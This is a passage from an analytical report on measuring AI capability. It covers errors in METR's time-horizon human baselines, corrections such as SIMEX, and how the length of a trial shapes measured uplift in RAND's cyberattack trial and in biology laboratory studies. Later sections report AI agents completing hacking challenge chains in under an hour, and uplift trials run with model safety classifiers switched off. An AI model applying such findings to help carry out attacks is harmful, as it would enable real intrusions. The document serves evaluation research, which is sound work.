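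As on Crucible, much of the increase probably isn't working time, because the site's clock starts when it publishes a problem rather than when someone first looks at it. Holmes and Schmitt therefore prefer the fastest five. METR avoids this issue, but it still has to decide what level of human skill the task length should represent.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

If every recorded human time is c times the true time, the logarithm of every task length is too high by log c. Each model's fitted curve shifts by that amount without changing shape, so β stays the same and the recorded horizon is c × h instead of h. On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against release date, every point moves up by log c, so the slope of the line through them, and therefore the doubling time, doesn't change.

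An error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor shifts forecasts by a fixed delay. If METR's times were ten times too long for people who know the code, every horizon would also be ten times too long for them. Reaching any given horizon would then take another 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at seven months each. An error in the doubling time changes forecasts more. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long adds 4.8.

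ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reader who cares about the pace of progress can ignore this error if it is the same for all tasks, but it matters to someone deciding whether a model can do a particular four-hour job.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious. Suppose the recorded time is k·t^(1+d), where t is the true time. If d is positive, the exaggeration gets worse as tasks get longer, and if d is negative, long tasks look too short compared with short ones. Taking logarithms gives

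log(recorded time) = log k + (1 + d) log t

The recorded horizon is therefore k·h^(1+d). Its logarithm grows 1 + d times as fast as log h, so the recorded doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + d. With d = 0.2, a true doubling time of seven months is recorded as about 5.8 months.

d depends on the range of task lengths over which the error is spread. If the lengths of the longest tasks are overstated by a factor of E compared with the shortest, and true lengths span a factor of R, then d = log E / log R. This table shows the recorded doubling time when the true one is seven months.

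| Long tasks, compared with short ones | Lengths span a factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as half as long as they should be | 10.0 months | 8.2 months | 7.6 months |
| Recorded as twice as long | 5.4 months | 6.1 months | 6.5 months |
| Recorded as five times as long | 4.1 months | 5.2 months | 6.0 months |

The January note for METR argues that because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, even an error that depends on length shouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. This reasoning applies much less to claims about the past year or two, when the leading models' horizons covered a far narrower range. The note acknowledges that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

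Several known problems with METR's human times make d negative. Reading time inflates the measured times for the shortest tasks, and the eight-hour limit on attempts reduces them for the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may also have attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this. All three effects would make progress look slower than it is.

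The opposite error appears in Kwa and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues from open-source projects. Its task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners try six of the tasks. The baseliners averaged 33 minutes on four tasks from the shortest category, to which Kwa and colleagues had assigned a length of 3.9 minutes, and 132 minutes on two tasks from the category assigned 120 minutes.

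Between the two categories, the annotators' times rise 31-fold, but the baseliners' rise only fourfold. If the baseliners' times are the true ones, 1 + d is log 31 / log 4, or about 2.5. Models from 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks. Dividing that by 1 + d, the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified should be about 58 days. Kwa and colleagues measured around 70. Six tasks is a very small sample, and models may also have improved faster on this benchmark for other reasons, but the timing error is large enough to explain the whole difference between 143 days and 70.

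In its study of other domains, METR adjusts human completion times for the chance that people fail. For OSWorld, which tests computer use through the screen, it divides every completion time by the overall human success rate of 72%. This raises all task lengths and time horizons by 38% but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

For practice papers modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for school students, METR instead estimated a success rate for each question, from 98% on the first to 10% on the last. Correcting for these rates raised the ratio between the longest and shortest question times from an assumed 5 to 49. A model that progresses from the first question to the last therefore doubles its time horizon 5.6 times instead of 2.3. METR reports a doubling time of about three months for this exam, which would have been roughly seven months without the correction. Allowing for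 failure is reasonable, since a question that most people can't answer is harder than its working time suggests, but the exam's apparently rapid trend depends heavily on this correction.

### When equal multiples of time are not equal steps

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found that this barely holds for questions about videos, where it used video length as a proxy for human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending such a shallow curve to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope is too shallow for more than half of the models.

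Human time predicts difficulty much better on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned earlier. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In their October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t with a flexible curve, f(log t), that never decreases. They used the same curve for all the AI systems, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI. They also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty.

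Both versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian calculated. Tasks in the flat stretch still vary in difficulty, but human completion time predicts their difficulty poorly.

Where difficulty rises slowly with human completion time, a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. Suppose difficulty rises a fifth as much with each doubling of human time between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere. The 3.9 doublings in that range would add only as much difficulty as 0.8 of a doubling elsewhere. A model whose horizon went from 2 to 30 minutes would therefore have improved about as much as one whose horizon went from 1 hour to 1 hour 43 minutes.

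Estimates change most for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons METR placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide, so the analysis gives little reason to revise recent horizons.

Errors in converting ability to human time distort the long-run trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without that conversion. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

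Comparisons between different parts of the chart are harder to defend. For instance, horizons could rise suddenly as models cross a flat stretch, even if their ability improves steadily.

The same problem could return at task lengths that METR has not yet tested. Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, and a working month is 167 hours. Models could reach a one-month horizon after a modest improvement if the curve is flat in that range, but horizons could stall while ability keeps rising if it is steep. Applying the seven-month doubling time to horizons of a month or more assumes that the curve stays straight, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must.

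## Long tasks for which human times are missing or uncertain

METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and most of its human times are estimates even for much shorter tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated lengths.

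Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, lack usable measured times. Roughly 40 of those take less than eight hours, so about one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated length, compared with five in six of the long ones.

Even the five measured times may not be real completion times. None can exceed eight hours, because attempts were limited to that length. Version 1.1 also includes five RE-Bench tasks, which count as eight-hour tasks only because the sessions lasted eight hours. If these are the five measured tasks, METR has never measured a completion time above eight hours.

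### When models solve the longest tasks

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. If a model solves nearly every task, the results set a lower limit on its time horizon but barely constrain how high it could be.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
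| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The long tasks added in version 1.1 helped for a while, lowering the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was more than five times the estimate. Lee reports that METR's David Rein urged people to take the warnings about noise in that result seriously.

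Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The wide intervals make it hard to check forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By March, Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the interval for Opus 4.6 includes everything from 15 to 40 hours, so METR's data couldn't show whether the forecast for December had already come true in February. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times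 for so many of the long tasks are guesses.

A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of this drop to RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and its success rate on three others was 86–100%, up from 25–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects the large effect a small number of tasks can have.

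Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days on version 1.1. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer task suite that METR published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks let METR test the best models on work they still fail, but the time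 horizons remain uncertain if the human times are estimates.

### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

METR's March 2026 error analysis gives the best evidence on how wrong the human times could be. METR compared successful attempts at the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, which it approximated by averaging the successful times. For tasks that had both an estimate made beforehand and at least one successful attempt, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64.

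Averaging several attempts reduces the error. With three successes, 80% of the averages should fall within a factor of about 1.8.

METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had finished, and baseliners had at most eight hours. Nobody has tested whether experts estimate 20-hour tasks as accurately as shorter ones. But the estimates may be more accurate than they appear, because the measured times METR checked them against also contain errors.

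Errors of this kind tend to inflate the longest estimates, even if experts guess too high as often as too low. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take 4 hours and 10 that really take 16 hours, and that experts estimate every length with the error METR found. About 9 of the four-hour tasks and 5 of the 16-hour tasks would get estimates of 16 hours or more. About two-thirds of the tasks labelled as 16 hours or longer would then be four-hour tasks, because the suite has ten times as many of them.

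With errors in the human-time labels, an AI system that can do every four-hour task but no 16-hour task would appear to solve two-thirds of the longest tasks, which raises its 50% horizon. The same errors lower 80% horizons, because some 16-hour tasks are labeled as taking four hours or less. When the system fails those tasks, it looks unreliable at a length it can handle.

How far this applies to METR's 26 estimated long tasks depends on why they have no measured times. METR estimates a task's time if nobody attempted it or nobody succeeded. If three skilled people each worked on a four-hour task for eight hours, the chance that all three would fail is less than 1%, assuming the usual spread of completion times and that nobody quits. Three such failures would be strong evidence that the task is long, so its estimate would be less likely to be too high. There is no such evidence if nobody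 tried the task. METR could make its estimates easier to judge by reporting how many people tried each long task and how long each person worked on it.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

Researchers can't remove unknown errors from the recorded times, but they can add more errors and see how the results change. METR did this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". For each level of added noise, METR made 200 copies of the data, multiplied the task lengths in each copy by random factors, and recalculated the horizons. The random factors were larger for estimated lengths than for measured ones, and METR left tasks under a minute unchanged.

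METR then fitted this curve:

horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(γλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and γ describes how strongly the horizon responds to it. The original data correspond to λ = 0. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise.

For Opus 4.6, the result was 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, a drop of 36%. This implies that adding noise a second time multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, so METR divided by 1.57 to remove the effect of the original noise.

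The method relies on a trend continuing into a range with no data, and the trend varies a lot. Adding noise a second time to the data for Opus 4.6 could leave its horizon unchanged or make it 150% longer. Overall, METR judges that task-length errors may exaggerate the leading models' 50% horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected.

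The correction is small compared with the pace of progress. On version 1.1, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 36% cut equals about two months of progress, and a 60% cut equals about four.

In a simpler check, METR capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours. METR concludes that the long horizons are not produced by gross overestimates of a few long tasks. The check is fairly weak, though, because it does not correct errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours. Also, a horizon above eight hours is longer than any task in the capped data, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

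| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; generally within 5–10% for other models |
| Errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons. Its published confidence intervals account for that choice but treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, so most of their width comes from having so few tasks. Errors in the human times matter more for shifting the leading models' horizons in one direction than for widening the intervals.

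### Where human times for hacking tasks come from

Cybersecurity researchers can get human times from capture-the-flag competitions, a source that METR lacks. Organisers often record how long it took before the first team solved each challenge, so a benchmark built from old competitions may include a human time for every task that somebody solved.

A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, not a typical expert's. If 100 similar competitors try a challenge and their times vary as much as METR's baseliners' do, the fastest will take about a seventh of the median time. A seven-hour challenge would then be recorded as one hour long, and an AI system that could solve it would get far too little credit. Other features of competitions work in the opposite direction. The clock may keep running while a team works on another challenge, and several teammates may share the work.

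Experts can estimate how long a task would take even if nobody has finished it, but an expert who knows the solution may forget to allow for dead ends. Measuring how long professionals take avoids this problem, provided that enough of them succeed.

In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, with estimated expert times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. In a follow-up post, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters listed the human time estimates and the use of only one attempt per model among the study's limitations.

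Peters's work led to the creation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* advertised short-term paid work for security professionals to supply real completion times on tasks matched to their skills. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that ten professionals took part. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

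Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months is a 30-fold increase, whereas doubling every five months would give about a threefold increase. Most of the difference must come from an unusually large jump in ability or from changes in the measurement, such as new human times, different tasks or more generous testing conditions. The two horizons shouldn't be used to estimate a trend.

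| Study | Human times | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Estimated | 50% | 5 months, over about five years of models |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From a study of ten professionals | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Lyptus Research and AISI roughly agree about the recent pace, despite using different tasks and human times. Over the longer period, however, the Lyptus study's doubling time is almost twice that of Peters's first study. Errors in human times that grow or shrink with task length could have caused some of this difference.

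### How a token budget changes the horizon

An AI system's token budget can affect its measured time horizon as much as the human times do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. They re-ran only the tasks it had failed at the lower budget.

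Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. If every run were independent and the odds of success fell with task length at METR's average rate, a second attempt with no extra tokens would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 8.5 hours. But a model that fails a task once usually fails it again, so a second attempt would add much less than that. Re-running the failures at the old budget as well would have shown how much the extra tokens contributed.

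AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare them over time. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and only a few measured human times for them. Even with the token limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate time horizons.

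AISI's six successes out of six don't show whether the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is close to the length of these tasks or far beyond it. A model that could solve 80% of tasks of this length would still have a 26% chance of solving all six.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which account for about six of those hours. The run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated time, because the remaining steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the steps the model completed.

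A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 out of 10. If the estimate of 14 hours is right, these results suggest that Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon above 14 hours on such attacks and GPT-5.5 has one below. But if the estimate were off by a factor of 4, the task would take a human 3.5 or 56 hours. Estimating each step separately may make the total more accurate, since some errors cancel out, but it doesn't help if the experts are consistently too optimistic.

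The token budget also affects these results. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

### Paying people to work for longer

The most direct remedy is to let baseliners work past eight hours. Suppose a task has a median length of 24 hours, people may spend up to 48 hours on it, and nobody gives up. With the usual spread of times, about 81% would finish. Three successes would take an average of 3.7 attempts and 98 paid hours. At $75 an hour, the middle of METR's pay range, that would cost about $7,400 before bonuses. For 26 such tasks, the total would be about $190,000.

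Collecting human baselines for a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would require about 680 paid hours, or $51,000. Real costs would be higher, since often fewer than half of METR's baseliners succeeded even on much shorter tasks. It would also be hard to find skilled people willing to spend a month or two on an artificial task without AI, and developers might release several new models before the baseliners finished.

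Timing people on tasks that take one to five days is worthwhile, because three successful attempts would narrow the likely error in the estimated human time from a factor of about 4 to less than 2. For tasks that take months, researchers will probably have to rely on estimates or on records of real projects. The people in those projects will mostly have worked in teams.

### Predicting human times from model results

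A method called BRIDGE predicts missing human times from which AI models succeed at each task. It estimates how difficult each task is for AI, then uses the tasks with known human times to learn how that difficulty relates to time. For example, if tasks that only the two newest models can solve usually take people about six hours, BRIDGE would predict about six hours for an untimed task that only those two models can solve.

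This is much cheaper than hiring people, but it works only where difficulty for AI rises with human time. It doesn't rise in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks, so model results there can't distinguish a 3-minute task from a 25-minute one. At the long end, a task that every model fails could be slightly or far too hard. Converting its difficulty to hours would also require extrapolating beyond the longest measured human times, where the predictions are needed most.

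Predicted times can also hide differences between AI and people. In METR's experiment with its own code, maintainers needed less than five minutes to add some simple comments, but three models failed in about 30 attempts. Anyone who predicted the human time from these failures would class the task as long and wrongly count the failures as evidence that models struggle with long tasks.

The method is more useful for checking estimates. If an expert says that a task takes 20 hours but models complete it about as often as most two-hour tasks, researchers could pay somebody to attempt it. Checking the most suspicious estimates first would probably improve the data more than timing randomly chosen tasks.

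### Measuring without task length

Some measures don't use human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score without converting it to a human quantity, so it can cover tasks that nobody has timed. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this makes the result harder to interpret, since a score doesn't correspond to any particular amount of human work.

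METR's expenditure horizon measures human work in dollars, but calculates them from estimated hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT project and asked Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the true figure were 48 hours, the human work would cost three times as much and AI agents would compare better. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, though the interviews did cover time spent on failed ideas, which accounted for most of the work.

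Another option is to find the task length at which people become more reliable than the AI system. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates this length from METR's data, and the figure in its title is about 845,000 years. The figure is absurdly large because Claude had roughly caught up with METR's baseliners, so their success curves barely cross. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves for Claude Opus 4.5 would cross at 35.9 minutes. This measure depends even more on the human data than METR's does.

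AI companies can also test their systems on real work and sort the results by estimated human time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did so for research tasks inside the company.

| Estimated human work | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these figures into rough time horizons, if the typical task is near the middle of each range. The 50% horizon would have been about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. That is close to the recent doubling time on METR's tasks, although the horizons are far shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6. Real research work is messier than METR's tasks, and OpenAI's estimates may assume that the person already knows the project.

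Agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on its estimated length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The October success rates for shorter and longer tasks differed by only 11 percentage points. A manager deciding what to give an agent would learn more from results on similar jobs than from an estimate of how long the job would take a person.

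## How the length of a trial changes the measured effect of AI help

Trials of AI help have a time limit, and participants who haven't finished by then usually count as failures. If AI mainly makes people faster, the time limit determines how much AI raises the success rate.

### A gap that opens and then closes

Suppose a task takes people 40 hours on average without AI and 20 hours with it. Suppose also that completion times follow an exponential distribution, so anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already spent. The share of people who finish within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/40) without AI and 1 − e^(−t/20) with it, so the measured uplift is

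gap = e^(−t/40) − e^(−t/20)

| Trial length | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Gap | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.5% | 4.9% | 2 points | 1,040 |
| 8 hours | 18% | 33% | 15 points | 140 |
| 28 hours | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 60 |
| 160 hours | 98% | Almost 100% | 2 points | 490 |

The last column shows roughly how many people a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting the gap, using the one-sided 5% test that Hong and colleagues planned for. The AI halves the average working time in every row, but it would look nearly useless in both a one-hour trial and a 160-hour trial.

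To find the peak, let a be the completion rate without AI (1/40 per hour) and b the rate with it (1/20 per hour). At first, the AI arm produces new finishers faster. Later it starts to run out of people who haven't finished, and the control arm catches up. The gap is largest when both arms are producing new finishers at the same rate, which means a·e^(−at) = b·e^(−bt). Solving for t gives

t = ln(b/a)/(b − a)

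Here b is twice a, so the peak comes at ln 2 divided by the difference in rates, 0.693/0.025, or about 28 hours.

Other measures of uplift change differently with time. The ratio of the two success rates falls steadily, from 1.98 after one hour to 1.02 after 160 hours. The ratio of the odds rises from 2 to 56 over the same period. An accurate summary of the same trials could therefore report that the effect of AI grows or that it shrinks as people get more time, depending on the measure used.

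AI could also help people do things they could never have done alone. Suppose only 10% of people would ever finish a task without AI and 40% would with it, and those who can finish take 20 hours on average either way. The gap in completion rates is then 10 points after 8 hours, 23 after 28 hours and 30 after 160 hours. A pure gain in speed gives similar gaps of 15 points after 8 hours and 25 after 28 hours, so only the 160-hour trial would clearly distinguish the two kinds of help.

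### RAND's eight-hour hacking trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a trial for AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants tried three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a full attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results. A follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gives the time limit as eight hours.

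Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background.

An 18-point gap would be large if real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If half the participants were novices and 30% of the novices without AI finished, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 39 points. The difference between 18 and 5 points is even less certain.

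That difference also isn't good evidence that AI helps novices more. If AI halved everyone's working time, it would raise the eight-hour completion rate by 18 points for novices who would average 30 hours alone. It would raise the rate by only 5 points for technical participants who would average 2.7 hours alone, because about 95% of them would finish in time without AI. Aguirre and colleagues found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. This points more directly to a larger benefit for novices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant either.

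Comparing only the people who finish before the deadline can hide a gain in speed. In the constructed example, AI doubles everyone's speed, but those who finish within eight hours take 3.9 hours on average without it and 3.7 with it. The averages are close because the deadline removes the slow attempts from both groups.

The gains for novices were strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. But fewer people reached the later questions, so the trial was less likely to detect a benefit there.

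If AI helps only with getting started, even an eight-hour trial may exaggerate its lasting value. Suppose it saves four hours of learning at the beginning and changes nothing later. With the earlier 40-hour average, the gap would peak at about 10 points after four hours, then fall to 9 points after eight hours and 5 after 28.

Delays also have a larger effect in short trials. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the original example, losing one hour to refusals would cut the eight-hour gap from 15 points to 11, but the 28-hour gap only from 25 to 24.

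### What a floor effect hides

Tasks with many stages are especially prone to floor effects because a person has to finish all of them. Suppose the 40-hour task consists of five stages that take 8 hours each on average, and AI halves each one to 4 hours. After eight hours, 0.4% of people without AI and 5.3% of people with it would have finished the whole task. That gap of 5 percentage points is a third of the gap for a single-stage task with the same average times. After 28 hours, the gap for the five-stage task would be 55 points.

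A floor effect can hide a small or moderate benefit from AI, but not a very large one. If 78 people with AI attempt a hard chain and none completes it, their true success rate is probably below 4%. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't let most people like its participants carry out a difficult attack in one working day. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI brought them closer to succeeding.

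In their June 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

So the harder chains could be completed in eight hours with good enough help. A trial that gave novices these agents might have found a gap of almost 100 points on chains where RAND found almost none. However, the follow-up changed both the models and how people use them, since an agent does the work itself while a chatbot mostly gives advice. It doesn't show how much each change contributed.

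RAND's researchers also ran the agents themselves, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one. In at least one case, an AI model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target system.

The same challenges are now too easy for comparing AI systems. If two agents both solve everything within an hour, an eight-hour trial would show no difference between them. This ceiling effect would hide differences as much as the floor effect did. Sperisen and colleagues think hacking tests of this type may be close to that ceiling.

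### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues lasted far longer, but its main result was still close to the lowest possible value. Most earlier public studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, including a RAND team exercise published in 2024, tested planning on paper or finding information.

The novices attended sessions five days a week and were not allowed to study the subject at home. They could attempt each laboratory task as often as they liked. The instructions stated a goal but no method. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI before the researchers assigned them to an arm.

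The AI arm used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

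The interval for the core sequence is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The pooled estimate comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all the tasks after seeing that few people had finished. They conclude that a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

Growing cells is the only task with enough successes to study how the gap depends on time. Half of the AI arm had succeeded within 31 days of the task opening, and half of the internet arm within 45 days. Exponential curves set to match the final success rates fit this well, predicting 32 and 46 days. On those curves, the gap would peak after about 55 days, close to the 53 days the task was open. Eight weeks was therefore close to the ideal length for detecting a gap on this task, and a longer trial would probably have found a smaller one.

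The trial was much too short for the later tasks. Participants could begin another part of the core sequence only after they had succeeded at growing cells, and by the time half of the internet arm had done so, about eight days were left. A further task outside the core sequence didn't open until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. An eight-week trial can therefore leave participants only a week or two for some tasks.

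In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, offer another explanation for the low success rates. They examine a step in which participants had to choose the right materials. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill.

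But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of those were right. The laboratory notebooks showed that just 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues think the models' wrong advice may partly explain the result, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The effect could be much larger in a new trial of the same length with current models.

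### Computer-based biology with more time per question

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) found a large benefit from AI help for work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with time limits from 1.5 hours for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a long design exercise. They earned $28 or $50 an hour, depending on the work, with no bonus for correct answers.

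Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 usually completed one programming task each, either with or without AI. The alternation was fixed in advance instead of random, so the evidence is a little weaker than that from a fully randomised trial.

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe the people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

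Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so the study shows how the gap between the arms changed over time. Scores in the AI arm rose with time on most of the problem sets, while scores in the control arm hardly changed. AI seems to have enabled people to do something new more than it sped them up, since a control arm that was merely slower should have started to catch up. But participants could stop when they felt they had made no progress since their last guess, so some in the control arm may have given up before more time could help them.

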